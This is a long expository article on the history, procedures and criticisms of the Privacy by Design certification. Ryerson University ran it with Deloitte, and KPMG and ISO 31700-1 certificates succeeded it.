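# The Privacy by Design Certification at Ryerson University

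## Where the certification came from and who ran it

Ryerson University in Toronto (renamed Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022) issued the Privacy by Design certification between 2015 and 2018 to products, services and organizations that met a set of privacy requirements. The professional services firm Deloitte examined each applicant and reported its findings. A research centre at Ryerson then checked that the applicant had closed any gaps, and issued the certificate. Deloitte's *Privacy by Design*, a brochure for prospective applicants, describes this division of work.

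The requirements came from Privacy by Design, a framework for building privacy into systems and business practices from the start. Its creator, Ann Cavoukian, was Ontario's privacy regulator before she led the Ryerson centre.

### The commissioner and her seven principles

Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner reports to the provincial legislature and is independent of the government. The office oversees the laws on how public bodies and health-care providers handle personal information. Cavoukian held the post from 1997 to 2014 and was the first commissioner reappointed for a third term, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Dr. Ann Cavoukian, Information Privacy Commissioner, 1997-2014*. In *Why Privacy is Essential to Preserving Our Freedoms*, Cavoukian (2021) recalled that coming to the post as a psychologist rather than a lawyer gave her "a very different perspective".

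Some of her work was ordinary enforcement. In 2008 she ruled on a complaint from the British group Privacy International about video cameras across Toronto's transit system. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy and Video Surveillance in Mass Transit Systems* covers the case. She accepted the cameras as a lawful safety measure but made 13 recommendations. One was to cut the maximum time for keeping footage from seven days to 72 hours, unless an investigation needed it. CTV News' *Privacy controls urged on TTC security camera plan* reported that another was an independent annual audit.

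She also worked alongside the organizations she regulated. Her office and OLG, the province's lottery and gaming corporation, collaborated on a facial recognition system for casinos, due in 2011, which was to identify gamblers who had asked to be kept away. The system would unlock a person's record only when the camera detected that person's face, and no single key could open the whole database. This was what she meant by Privacy by Design, because the casino could use facial recognition while protecting its other customers' privacy. When the journalist Brian Jackson asked about her biggest accomplishment, she named Privacy by Design. She told him in *Exit interview* that regulators could no longer protect privacy after the fact because most breaches go unknown and unreported.

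The framework dates from the 1990s. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, set it out as seven Foundational Principles, which in plain words are:

1. **Proactive not reactive:** anticipate privacy risks and prevent the harm, instead of repairing it afterwards.
2. **Privacy as the default setting:** protect people's data even if they do nothing.
3. **Privacy embedded into design:** make protection part of the system's architecture, not an add-on.
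4. **Full functionality:** achieve privacy together with other legitimate goals, such as security, without unnecessary trade-offs.
5. **End-to-end security:** keep data secure from the moment of collection until its destruction.
6. **Visibility and transparency:** tell people what you collect and why, and let outsiders verify that you keep your promises.
7. **Respect for user privacy:** put the individual's interests first, with strong defaults, proper notice and usable options.

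An examiner could not test a product against these lines as they stand, as Cavoukian knew. In longer guidance from her time as commissioner, she wrote that the principles "may be used for developing more detailed criteria" for audits. She went some way towards such criteria herself by attaching specific fair information practices, the older rules on which most privacy laws rest, to four of the principles (the default setting, security, transparency and respect for users). Under the default setting, for example, a company should collect only the data its stated purpose requires and destroy it once that purpose is fulfilled. Someone with access to the company's systems can check whether it does both.

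The remaining three principles are looser. Being proactive implies, among other things, "a clear commitment, at the highest levels" to strong privacy standards. Full functionality means documenting all interests, agreeing on metrics and rejecting trade-offs "as often being unnecessary". Two competent examiners could easily disagree about whether a company had done that. Whoever turned the principles into a checklist would have a lot of discretion.

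In October 2010 an international conference of privacy regulators in Jerusalem unanimously passed a resolution that recognized Privacy by Design as an essential component of privacy protection. The regulators endorsed the approach and encouraged its adoption, but they did not write requirements for a product to meet. Cavoukian and her office afterwards often called the framework an international standard, which overstates its status, at least in the sense that matters for certification. As late as December 2018, *Privacy and Security by Design* (Cavoukian, 2018) listed a new committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that was to produce a standard on the subject.

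### The separate jobs in a certification

Most of the vocabulary of certification comes from ISO standards. UNI's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012* (2012) calls the certification of products, services and processes a "third party" activity, meaning that someone other than the supplier or the customer attests that the product, service or process meets stated requirements. Those requirements, together with the rules and procedures for applying them, make up a certification scheme, a term that the European Union Agency for Railways' *Certification scheme* reproduces from the same standard.

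The scheme owner develops and maintains those rules. It can be a government authority or a trade association, and NIST's *Scheme Owner* notes that it can also be the certification body itself. An assessor examines the applicant and reports the findings to the certification body, which uses them to decide whether to grant the certificate. One organization may do several of these jobs. The ISO standard for certification bodies is meant to make them work in a "competent, consistent, and impartial manner", according to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*.

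Another organization, the accreditor, checks the certification bodies. In Canada this is the Standards Council of Canada, which assesses them independently through a formal process (Standards Council of Canada, 2024). The council's *Product, Process & Service* calls this "checking the checkers".

Ryerson was the certification body, and Deloitte was the assessor. It is less clear who owned the scheme. Ryerson offered the program and Cavoukian had written the principles, but Deloitte turned those principles into 30 criteria and credited one of its own partners, Sylvia Kingsmill, with developing the program together with the Ryerson centre. Deloitte named no accreditor in its brochure. It called its experts "Privacy by Design accredited", but that describes the individuals and does not mean that an outside authority had examined Ryerson as a certification body.

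### The Ambassadors

Cavoukian gave out a Privacy by Design title years before Ryerson began certifying. In November 2009 her office, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, named the research firm Nymity a "Privacy by Design Ambassador". The office's *Nymity recognized as Privacy by Design Ambassador for role in advancing privacy* (2009) announced the honour along with a paper the two had produced together. The formal program began on 8 September 2010 with 27 individuals and two organizations.

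Individuals were named Privacy by Design Ambassadors for persistently urging organizations to build privacy in, and organizations for making the principles part of their daily operations. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *One-of-a-kind, Privacy by Design Ambassador Program recognizes individuals and organizations* (2010), the individuals included Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, and several heads of Canadian technology companies. One of these company heads, Karl Martin, had presented his firm's privacy technology at two of the commissioner's events. The two organizations were Nymity and Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded corporation that invests in electronic health records and had made privacy impact assessments a condition of its funding.

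People could nominate candidates under guidelines that the office posted on its Privacy by Design website, and Cavoukian made the choice. The clearest account of how she chose concerns the Ontario Brain Institute, a research funder that became an Ambassador in October 2012, when only eight organizations in the world held the title. Cavoukian wrote on the institute's blog that she had designated it herself because it had consulted her office before launching its brain research database, collected data only with patients' express consent, and disclosed data only after removing identifying information.

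These reasons are sensible and specific. But the Ontario Brain Institute (2012) stated in its announcement that it was still building the research platform, so there was no finished system to test. Cavoukian was recognizing a commitment, as she said herself.

That is the main difference between such a title and an assessment. An assessor looks for evidence that the applicant meets each item on a written list of requirements, and may find that it falls short. The commissioner's announcements gave reasons for praise but no examiner's findings. The program was meant to spread the idea through its ambassadors, not to test them. Biometric Update's *Natural Security named Privacy by Design Ambassador* quotes Cavoukian on their "vital role in raising awareness" when the French company Natural Security joined in 2013.

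Companies still had an obvious use for a title from a regulator. Digital Locksmiths (2012), a Montreal security firm, announced its title in a press release, in which its chief executive said that the company embedded Privacy by Design in all its products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Aislelabs named Privacy by Design Ambassador* (2014), the Ambassadors by February 2014 included Aislelabs and Euclid Analytics, two mobile location analytics firms, which track where people's phones go. Customers of such firms, and the public, might reasonably want more assurance than the commissioner's good opinion.

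### From the regulator's office to Ryerson

On 19 March 2014, Ryerson announced that Cavoukian would become executive director of a new Institute for Privacy and Big Data on 1 July. She still had more than three months left in her term as commissioner. She was already a distinguished visiting professor at Ryerson, according to the release, *Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, to lead Ryerson University institute* (2014). The office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario issued the French version, *La commissaire à l'information et à la protection de la vie privée/Ontario* (2014), under its own name, with one press contact at the office and another at the university.

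Ryerson moved the work of its business school's Privacy and Cyber Crime Institute into the new institute in the Faculty of Science. The provost, Mohamed Lachemi, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Ryerson doubles down on privacy with Cavoukian*, that big data had kept coming up as a theme while the university was drafting its five-year plan. Cavoukian's term was ending at the same time, and she said Ryerson "made me an offer I couldn't refuse". She was the one who wanted the word "privacy" in the institute's title.

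The main objectives that Ryerson announced in March 2014 were research, teaching and a home for start-ups. They did not include certification, though the university's proposal to position the start-ups' products as "Privacy by Design applications" came close to certification.

The move took away Cavoukian's legal powers. She played down the loss to the IAPP, saying that she had "rarely relied on the big stick" and hoped companies would see she was there to help them. But a commissioner can investigate an organization without its consent, as Toronto's transit operator had found. The head of a university institute has to offer companies something they want, such as a certificate they can show to customers.

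She announced the Privacy by Design certification at a data security symposium in Toronto, some months before the launch. Channel Daily News reported that Ryerson would run it in partnership with Deloitte and that any company could apply, including those that only distribute other firms' products. She made a commercial case for it, telling the audience that customers who get an assurance of privacy "will thank you with their repeat business".

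By the time of the launch, the unit had become the Privacy and Big Data Institute. It later took the name Privacy by Design Centre of Excellence, under which it certified an identity management platform in April 2018, as Biometric Update's *Vision-Box receives Privacy by Design certification for Orchestra platform* reported, and relaunched the program with KPMG by that December. The Ontario government also had a Privacy by Design centre of excellence, which Cavoukian mentioned in her 2014 exit interview, before Ryerson's unit took the name.

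The certification launched on 25 May 2015. According to the law firm Hunton, the Ryerson centre published an Assessment Control Framework and an application form with its announcement. Successful applicants could display a "Certification Shield" to show consumers that they had "withstood the scrutiny of a rigorous third party assessment".

The program was not affiliated with the Ontario privacy commissioner's office, and a certificate did not signify compliance with the province's privacy laws. Deloitte stated this in a note at the end of its brochure for the program, but a reader could easily have taken the certificate for something official, because Deloitte introduced Cavoukian in the brochure as a three-term commissioner. Earlier in the brochure, Deloitte had also promoted Privacy by Design as "virtually assuring regulatory compliance—no matter where you operate". That claim is hard to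 reconcile with the note, which is more credible because neither a university nor an accounting firm could decide whether a company had obeyed the law in Ontario or anywhere else.

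## How a product was assessed and certified

Every application began on Ryerson's website, and Deloitte sent its own prospects there too. The Ryerson centre reviewed the application and forwarded the details to Deloitte, and the applicant then made a separate agreement with Deloitte for the assessment. ENISA, the European Union's agency for network and information security, mentions that agreement in its *Recommendations on European Data Protection Certification* (2017), which surveyed eight schemes.

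Next, Deloitte and the applicant agreed on the scope. The assessment could cover all the personal information that an organization held, including medical and employee records, or only one line of business, function or system. A company could therefore submit a carefully built app and leave out a poorly managed marketing database. Deloitte told successful applicants that they could display the certification "on your website and/or product or offering", so a visitor to the website could easily have thought that a certificate for one product covered the whole company.

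### The examination and the Privacy Scorecard

Deloitte's privacy and security staff reviewed the applicant's material manually, took samples and interviewed people at the company. They checked the system's architecture and how the company handled information against a list of controls. A control is a measure that limits a risk, such as a rule that only billing staff can open payment records.

Deloitte visited the premises only "where required", and did not explain in its brochure what would make a visit necessary. It carried out data discovery only "where requested". In data discovery, an examiner searches a company's systems to find out what personal data they contain and in which country the company keeps it. The search can turn up data that nobody would mention in an interview, such as a forgotten copy of a customer list.

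The applicant received preliminary observations and responded to the recommendations before Deloitte finalized its report, so an applicant could fix a fault before the result became final. This was good for the product's users, but nobody could tell from the certificate whether a product had been sound from the start or the company had fixed it during the assessment. That fits a little awkwardly with the framework's first principle, which is to prevent problems instead of repairing them.

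Deloitte's final report, the Privacy Scorecard, listed gaps in the system's design and the company's policies, traced personal information from collection to disposal, and analyzed which laws, codes and contracts the company had to comply with. As is ordinary in consulting, it also compared the company's current state with a "desired state of risk management" chosen by the company itself.

An applicant had to address any rating below "satisfactory" before receiving full certification. As Deloitte worded the rule, an excellent rating on one item could not make up for a poor rating on another. Deloitte's brochure does not describe the rest of the scale or the evidence needed for a "satisfactory" rating.

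The Scorecard was a restricted-use document. Its holder could share the results with business partners, but the public got no version of it. EuroPriSe, a European privacy seal covered in ENISA's survey, published a short public report on each evaluation.

### The certificate and its renewal

Once the Scorecard was finished, the file went back to Ryerson, which verified that the applicant had closed the gaps and then decided whether to certify. According to Deloitte, Ryerson worked from the gaps that the firm had already identified, so a gap that Deloitte had missed would probably not have come up at this stage. Deloitte did not say whether Ryerson looked at the repaired system or accepted the applicant's documents as proof. Biometric Update described the same two stages for the identity management platform certified in April 2018, but it called Ryerson's part "a final compliance assessment",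 which sounds like a second examination, a broader job than the one Deloitte described.

Ryerson then put the company's name on a public validation page, where anyone could check that the certificate was still current. This was useful because a company can leave an expired seal on its website for years.

The holder had to renew the certification every year, and could do so for up to two years. ENISA gave the validity as three years, which fits one initial year and two renewals. After that, a company presumably needed a new assessment, though Deloitte did not say so. To renew, the holder attested that nothing significant had changed and paid a fee, which ENISA did not record. ENISA also listed the cost of certification and the length of the process as "not specified". Each applicant made its own agreement with Deloitte, so the price may well have varied with the scope.

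Renewal by attestation was the weakest part of the procedure because the company itself judged whether changes to its product mattered. A software company may change its product every week, and an engineer who adds an outside analytics tool may not think of it as a privacy change, even if the tool sends customers' data to another firm. Deloitte had recommended certification in its brochure as a way to get independent testing instead of more self-reporting, but after the first year the program relied on self-reporting.

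For the Ryerson program, ENISA's survey listed only the attestation and the fee under surveillance after certification. Other schemes in the survey included checks on certificate holders. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, auditors return in the first and second years to verify that the organization still complies, and the certification body can suspend the certificate if the organization refuses to let them in. CNIL, the French data protection authority, could check the holder of its privacy seal at any time.

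### From seven principles to 30 criteria

Deloitte used 30 criteria, which it called measurable, and wrote 107 illustrative controls. Its scorecard linked the results to the seven principles. Deloitte also rated applicants' practices against older, more concrete lists, including the privacy principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the accounting profession's Generally Accepted Privacy Principles.

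Ryerson published its Assessment Control Framework at the launch, and in 2017 ENISA found the criteria and controls on the university's website. Levin's 2018 article *Privacy by Design by Regulation* cited a version of the assessment document that Kingsmill had dated October 2017. Outsiders could therefore read the criteria Deloitte applied, but not its findings. Publishing the list was good practice. ENISA quotes an ISO standard under which competent people should explain any ambiguous requirement and make the explanation available to everyone with an interest in it.

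The framework is now hard to find. The nearest substitute is Cavoukian's list of fair information practices for each principle. Deloitte may have worded and divided its criteria differently, but her list is specific enough for a worked example.

The table below applies the principle of privacy as the default setting to a hypothetical app that charges drivers for parking. The first two columns follow Cavoukian's guidance, and the third gives evidence that an examiner might ask for.

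| Practice | What Cavoukian required | Possible evidence for the parking app |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose specification | Tell people why you collect their data, at or before the time of collection | The sign-up screen, compared with a list of everything the app records |
| Collection limitation | Collect only what the stated purposes need | A reason for each item in the database, such as the licence plate or date of birth |
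| Data minimization | Start from interactions that do not identify anyone, and keep records hard to link | A way to pay without an account, or a record of why the company rejected one |
| Limits on use, retention and disclosure | Use data only for purposes the person has agreed to, then destroy it securely | A retention schedule, deletion logs and contracts with any firm that receives the data |
| Presumption of privacy | Where the need for data is unclear, choose the most protective setting | The settings on a newly installed copy, with location sharing switched off |

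An examiner can answer most of these questions by inspecting the parking app, for example by checking whether it asks for a date of birth. If it does, the company has to explain why the app needs one.

The example also shows how a criterion differs from an illustrative control. "Keep parking records only as long as necessary" would be a criterion. A program that deletes the records every night would be a control that satisfies it, and so would a design that never stores the driver's exact location. If controls are only illustrations, an applicant can use a different measure and still pass. That flexibility is sensible because a hospital database and a parking app need different protections. It also leaves the examiner to decide whether an unlisted measure is as good as a listed one, and how long "necessary" is.

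The less specific principles take more work to assess. For the principle of being proactive, Cavoukian asked for evidence that an organization had established methods to recognize poor privacy designs and correct them before they did harm. In a further paper, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario listed activities for each principle and suggested the job titles of the people who should carry them out. An examiner can ask a named manager whether she did what the list requires. The Commissioner acknowledged that organizations differ in size and structure, which makes it hard to say who should be responsible for each activity.

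### Testing the design and testing the operation

An auditor can test a control's design or its operation. To test the design, the auditor checks that the control exists and would do its job if it worked as intended. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether it did work over a period, often several months.

Suppose the parking company promises to delete its records after 90 days. To test the design, an examiner reads the deletion program and confirms that it is set to run every night and covers the backup copies. To test the operation, the examiner picks some parking sessions from the past year and looks for records that should have been deleted. If the program had crashed in March and nobody had noticed, the examiner would discover this only through the second test.

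The procedure in Deloitte's brochure mainly tested design. The firm undertook to evaluate "whether a privacy or security control exists" and whether the company had designed it properly. Its sampling and its look at operational processes went somewhat further, since even a small sample of real records can expose a failure. But Deloitte did not say how long a control had to have worked.

Starting with the design makes sense because Deloitte aimed the program partly at organizations launching new products, and a new product has no history to test. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, likewise tells organizations in a self-assessment tool to design and implement their controls first, and to assess them thoroughly after they have operated for a certain period.

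The Ryerson program could have made that later assessment at the first renewal, when a certified product would have had a year of logs, complaints and deletion records for an examiner to sample. Instead, the holder only had to attest that nothing significant had changed. According to ENISA, the auditors who certify organizations under ISO/IEC 27001 review the documents in one stage and the evidence that staff follow them in another. A EuroPriSe evaluation of a service includes an audit of the data processing while it is running.

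An examiner can judge from an app's design whether it collects too much data. But under the transparency principle, Cavoukian wanted assurance that a technology was in fact "operating according to the stated promises and objectives", which no one can give from the design alone.

### Whether anyone could audit the principles

Engineers had complained about the seven principles well before Ryerson began certifying. The computer scientist Claudia Diaz argued in a talk at Oxford in November 2011, *Engineering Privacy by Design*, that such principles "remain vague and leave many open questions" for people who build systems. She had published a paper under the same title that year with Seda Gürses and Carmela Troncoso. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, a 2015 report on moving from policy to engineering, describes the seven principles as "characterising properties rather than instructions".

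Their remedy was to start from data minimization, so an engineer first works out what data the system can do without. Troncoso (2017) summarized the paper's two cases in a later set of slides, *Engineering Privacy by Design*. One was an online petition system that attaches no identity to a petition, and the other was a road toll system that sends no fine-grained data to the central server. The toll operator needs to know what a driver owes but doesn't need a detailed record of every journey.

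Deloitte did not give data minimization special priority in its brochure. Deloitte's rule on ratings would still have helped, because a company that collected far too much data could not have made up for it with excellent security. But the rule would have worked only if the examiners had been willing to question the company's purposes, since a company can justify collecting almost anything by stating a broad enough purpose.

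Levin, a law professor at Ryerson, found similar trouble in practice when he studied the casino and transit projects that Cavoukian had dealt with as commissioner. He and his colleagues interviewed seven people who had worked on them. Engineers at all levels said they could not use the principles in a helpful way. One member of the casino project recalled wondering how the principles would help "because it's so conceptual". Another compared the work with the seven principles only after several months, and Levin concluded that the team had fitted the principles to the engineering after the fact. The interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and Levin cautioned against generalizing from two projects.

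He thought it "probably not possible" to translate the principles into engineering in one uniform way. This objection applies less to certification, because an engineer has to know what to build, while an examiner has to know how good an existing design must be to pass. Levin accepted that standards for certification "could be quite detailed and quantitative", and he cited Deloitte's document for details of how the Ryerson program worked. A researcher he interviewed did not blame the principles, and thought that customers always describe what they want in their own terms and that engineers need the training to translate it.

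The 30 criteria therefore address the objection that nobody could check the principles. It is unclear whether two examiners would have reached the same rating, because Deloitte reported no trial in its brochure in which separate teams scored the same product. Detailed criteria can also encourage superficial compliance. Another of Levin's interviewees, from the legal and regulatory side, said that privacy "becomes a checklist" under regulation and that organizations then pay it lip service. Deloitte warned in its brochure that a "check the box" approach to compliance creates a false sense of security.

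The casino system shows how much room for disagreement would have remained. The team originally hoped to encrypt the face images of all visitors. One member objected that this made little sense because security officers had to be able to see the faces. The team then settled on the design in which an excluded gambler's face unlocks only that person's record. The same member recalled that the change also cut false alarms from 4% to under 2%. That is good evidence for Cavoukian's claim that privacy need not come at the expense of function.

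But the cameras still scanned everyone who walked in, and Levin wrote that the casinos had gone ahead "at a cost to the privacy of the many visitors". Two examiners applying the same principle could have rated this data collection differently. One who accepted the casino's purpose could have rated it satisfactory, because the system cannot spot an excluded gambler without scanning every face. Another might have asked whether the casino could have used a less intrusive method, such as the registration cards that one interviewee mentioned, and rated it lower.

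## What was certified, and the certificates that followed

The two best-documented Ryerson certificates went to a tool for detecting insurance fraud and a biometric platform for use at borders. Both handle sensitive data about large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. Ryerson may well have certified other products, so the total can't be inferred from these two.

From 2019, a different certification body issued the certificates, and the accounting firm KPMG, a rival of Deloitte, did the assessments. The table shows who did what for each certificate with a known issuer. MSECB appears to be a later name for PECB MS, and SMG is the Sustainable Management Group, a certification body in Ottawa.

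| Holder and product | Date | Rules | Assessor | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANATICS, insurance fraud detection | By May 2016 | Deloitte's 30 criteria | Deloitte | Ryerson |
| Vision-Box, Orchestra | April 2018 | Deloitte's 30 criteria | Deloitte | Ryerson |
| Vision-Box, Orchestra | 2019, later renewed | Probably KPMG's framework | KPMG | MSECB |
| Integrate.ai, consumer analytics | January 2020 | KPMG's framework | KPMG | PECB MS |
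| TELUS, Insights platform | About 2020 | Probably KPMG's framework | Probably KPMG | PECB |
| TELUS, Data for Good | October 2023 | ISO 31700-1 | KPMG | MSECB |
| Environics Analytics, data products | November 2023 | ISO 31700-1 | KPMG | MSECB |
| TELUS, generative AI support tool | May 2024 | ISO 31700-1 | KPMG | MSECB |
| Esri Canada, Managed Cloud Services | June 2026 | ISO 31700-1 | Apparently SMG | SMG |

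### A fraud detector for insurers

Canadian insurers set up CANATICS (Canadian National Insurance Crime Services), a non-profit, to look for organized fraud in their pooled claims data. A ring that stages collisions and spreads its claims over several insurers is easier to spot in the combined records. In February 2015, before it had sent insurers any alerts, CANATICS (2015) announced that it had become a Privacy by Design Ambassador. The alerts were due to start in the second quarter of that year.

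The certificate came later. *Canadian National Insurance Crime Services*, a May 2016 article by CANATICS, describes the organization as one of the first that Ryerson certified. If the alerts had started on schedule, the system had been running for about a year by then and Deloitte could have sampled real alerts, but CANATICS did not say whether Deloitte had.

CANATICS openly acknowledged the risks of pooling data. When several companies own the data and an outside supplier processes it, it is harder to say who is accountable for what. To address these risks, CANATICS listed safeguards that it said it had planned from the system's conception, as the principle of embedding privacy into design requires.

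Privacy was a standing item on CANATICS's governance agendas, and the board and its Privacy & Risk Management Committee regularly reviewed the safeguards. An examiner could confirm both from the minutes. These practices fit the principle of being proactive, for which Cavoukian wanted commitment from the top of the organization.

To protect privacy by default, CANATICS used only the minimum data required for "meaningful insurance fraud analytics" and masked all alerts and reports. How much this protected people depends on details that CANATICS left out. An analyst can nearly always argue that more data would make the analysis more meaningful. Somebody must also be able to unmask alerts, because an insurer cannot investigate one without knowing which claim it concerns.

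The safeguard that matters most to drivers is probably the requirement that insurers investigate an alert before deciding anything about the claim. CANATICS sent alerts only for highly suspicious activity, and an honest driver who happened to use the same body shop as a fraud ring would not lose a claim because of an alert alone. This safeguard comes closest to the principle of respect for user privacy. But the principle also calls for proper notice and usable options, and CANATICS mentioned no way for that driver to learn of the alert or contest it.

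For end-to-end security, CANATICS relied on its technology supplier, which it called a world leader in security but did not name. The supplier controlled access to the data, logged its use and protected it throughout its life. For transparency, CANATICS consulted privacy regulators regularly and published videos and answers to common questions on its website. Some of this was publicity, since the communications plan also promoted CANATICS's strategic goals.

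On full functionality, CANATICS said that it advanced both privacy and the fight against fraud with "no trade-off and no compromise", and offered itself as proof that big data and privacy need not conflict. This goes too far, because the system, like the casino's cameras, processes data about many honest people to find a few dishonest ones. That trade-off may be worth it, since a KPMG study put the cost of auto insurance fraud in Ontario at up to $1.6 billion a year.

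### A biometric platform for borders

Orchestra, from the Lisbon company Vision-Box, manages biographic and biometric data for airports, border agencies and civil identity programs. Its Ryerson certificate took effect on 4 April 2018, according to the company's announcement two weeks later (Vision-Box, 2018). The trade publication Security Informed later dated the certificate to May, but the company's announcement is better evidence because it was published closer to the event.

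Vision-Box said that certification conveyed "the capability to comply, natively, with any data protection framework in the world", and singled out the GDPR, which would take effect about five weeks later. Deloitte's brochure, however, had said that certification did not mean compliance even with Ontario's privacy laws.

Vision-Box's claim could not be true of any software, because data protection laws mostly govern what organizations do with data. A border agency that installs Orchestra still needs a lawful reason for taking fingerprints, and must decide how long to keep them and who may see them. Cavoukian was more careful in the same press release, saying that an organization using Orchestra "can configure the solutions, with confidence, to meet or exceed regulatory expectations". The certificate would stay on the vendor's website even if an organization configured the solutions badly.

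Vision-Box also told the public that certified software would manage their data the next time they crossed a border, which was true only where the border agency used Orchestra. Security Informed lists customers including Emirates, AirAsia, the Finnish Border Guard and Carrasco Airport in Uruguay.

Vision-Box's Orchestra platform is the clearest link between the Ryerson program and its successor. Vision-Box obtained a certificate for it from MSECB in 2019, when the company could still have renewed the Ryerson certificate by attestation. MSECB later renewed its own certificate after KPMG had audited the platform and submitted a detailed report, so at least this renewal followed a new outside review.

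### KPMG and a new issuer

In slides for a Ryerson event on 7 December 2018, Cavoukian explained why the program had moved to KPMG. She had chosen to work with Sylvia Kingsmill, by then a senior partner there, so that the "upgraded Certification seal" would prove compliance with the GDPR. Kingsmill had started her privacy career in the Ontario commissioner's office. Deloitte had credited her with developing the original program when she was a partner there, so she probably knew the criteria best.

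"Proof of compliance" was an overstatement, for the same reason as Vision-Box's claim. The GDPR provides for approved certifications, but Cavoukian didn't mention any such approval. She also told her audience that the program had "aligned with ISO, a leading accredited certification body", but ISO writes standards and other organizations do the certifying.

PECB MS issued the new certificates. It launched the program in partnership with KPMG, according to BetaKit's *Integrate.ai receives privacy certification developed by Ann Cavoukian*. KPMG had its own framework for testing products against the seven principles, so it took over both of Deloitte's jobs, writing the detailed rules and applying them, while PECB MS took over Ryerson's role. Ryerson kept a page about the certification on its website at the relaunch, but BetaKit's description of how the program worked did not mention the university.

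Integrate.ai, a Toronto company, announced its certificate in January 2020. Its software analyzes data on consumers' behaviour so that businesses can predict what consumers want. The company claimed to be the first AI company to hold the certification and said it would help protect consumers' personal information. Cavoukian praised the company, speaking of "conducting the assessment" and saying "we were impressed", as though she had been one of the assessors. BetaKit did not explain what part, if any, she played.

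In *Managing privacy risks in a virtual world*, KPMG promotes what it calls its "national Privacy by Design Certification Program" as a way for clients to demonstrate due diligence after a privacy breach, an investigation or a complaint. Two certificate holders soon faced complaints.

### Complaints about location data

The telecommunications company TELUS had a certificate from PECB for its Insights platform, according to WhatsYourTech.ca's *TELUS Fight Against COVID Cited by Privacy Professionals*. The platform holds records of which cell towers customers' phones connect to, without the customers' names or numbers. During the pandemic, TELUS gave the Public Health Agency of Canada access to it through the Data for Good program to study how people moved around the country.

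The agency's plan to keep collecting such data became public in December 2021, and 12 people complained to the federal privacy regulator. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) gives the most detailed public account of how a certified product worked. The platform held data on 9 million devices, and TELUS had replaced each device's identifiers with codes that are nearly impossible to reverse. Seven government employees could view records of individual devices on the platform but could not copy them. They could export only totals covering at least 20 devices and at least 24 hours, and TELUS checked the totals before releasing them.

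The regulator found no serious possibility that the agency could identify anyone and dismissed the complaints. This finding is good evidence for the platform's safeguards, and better than anything public about the Ryerson certificates. However, the regulator relied heavily on what the agency and TELUS had told it, and TELUS had not taken up the regulator's earlier offer to review the technical methods.

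But the complaints were against the government, and the regulator did not examine whether TELUS had collected and used its customers' locations lawfully. Jeremy Patzer, a Conservative member of Parliament, pressed TELUS on that point in committee, objecting that it took personal data "without clear consent". Another member asked how rigorous the certification had been. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Pamela Snively, the company's chief data and trust officer, began her reply by mentioning the years TELUS had spent building the platform. TELUS also told the committee that it had obtained the certification to reassure its customers, because no regulation covered this kind of data.

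The campaign group OpenMedia was harsher, describing the company's appeal to the social good as privacy "greenwashing" in *Mapping the Data Broker Economy (Blog 3)*. That label seems unfair to the technical safeguards, but the criticism is partly justified on transparency. Daniel Therrien, the federal privacy commissioner at the time, said that most of the people whose data the agency used did not know about it, and that both government and companies could have done more to tell them.

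The second holder, Pelmorex, owns The Weather Network. A Weather Network post about Apple's 2020 phone software, *Precise location is the only way to get precise forecast*, describes the network's English and French weather apps as "Privacy by Design" certified. The post doesn't name the issuer or give a date for the certification, so the certificate could have come from Ryerson or its successor.

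In September 2022, OpenMedia accused Pelmorex of selling app users' personal information through live bidding. Pelmorex's chief executive, Sam Sebastian, denied this and cited the company's "gold standard Privacy by Design certification", according to MobileSyrup's *Sunshine, light winds, and a 100 percent chance of personal data selling*. The certificate could hardly settle the matter, because the public had no way to know whether the assessor had examined the sale of data.

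Pelmorex also called its users' location data anonymous. The federal regulator described the same data as a time, a set of coordinates and a "pseudonymized user ID", a code used in place of the person's name. The regulator cited research on 1.5 million phone users in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Data showing where a phone is at night can often reveal where its owner lives. Pelmorex had a stronger case for the data it passed on. BlueDot, the data firm that supplied the health agency, told the regulator that Pelmorex obtained users' consent and gave BlueDot only aggregated data.

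No privacy regulator appears to have published a finding about either CANATICS or Orchestra. That is only weak evidence in their favour, because regulators see just "the tip of the iceberg", as Cavoukian put it in her 2018 slides.

### Certificates against an ISO standard

The ISO committee that Cavoukian had mentioned in 2018 finished its standard, ISO 31700-1, in early 2023. Kingsmill chaired the committee's Canadian counterpart. The standard has 30 requirements for consumer goods and services, the same number as Deloitte's criteria, though this may be a coincidence. The requirements cover matters such as assessing privacy risks, giving consumers information and preparing for a data breach. Tech Newsday's *Privacy by Design to become an ISO standard next month* (2023) reported that it would not at first be a conformance standard, the kind assessors use to certify organizations.

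Within nine months, companies were announcing certificates against the ISO standard. A certification body can check a product against any list of requirements, but if ISO did not design the list for certification, the assessor has to decide more of the details, such as what evidence is enough.

TELUS (2023) announced the first certificate on 25 October 2023. It covered Data for Good, the program that the privacy regulator had examined. TELUS said the certificate recognized the program as an example of best practice in removing identifying details from data. KPMG evaluated the program and gave it a "clean report".

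A week later, Environics Analytics (2023), a Toronto marketing data company, announced a certificate from MSECB, also after an assessment by KPMG. Environics said it had qualified by following the seven principles and did not mention the standard's 30 requirements. TELUS had also said that KPMG checked its program against the seven principles. The new certificates may therefore have differed less from the old ones than one would expect from the ISO number.

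The assessments did lead to changes at Environics. A second firm, Replica Analytics, examined the risk that someone could identify individuals in the company's data. Environics then adopted synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The company said the certificate would assure clients that its products "meet regulations and standards", another claim about legal compliance.

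A privacy certificate does not settle every objection to a product. In 2022, OpenMedia criticized Environics Analytics for sorting Canadians into 67 groups with labels such as "Asian Sophisticates" and "Indigenous Families", and warned that this could lead to discrimination. A company could protect each person's data very well and still sort people this way. Environics still held the certificate in January 2025, when it described the certificate as an "accreditation" in *Canada's Premier Data and Analytics Provider Achieves Multiple Security and Compliance Certifications* (2025).

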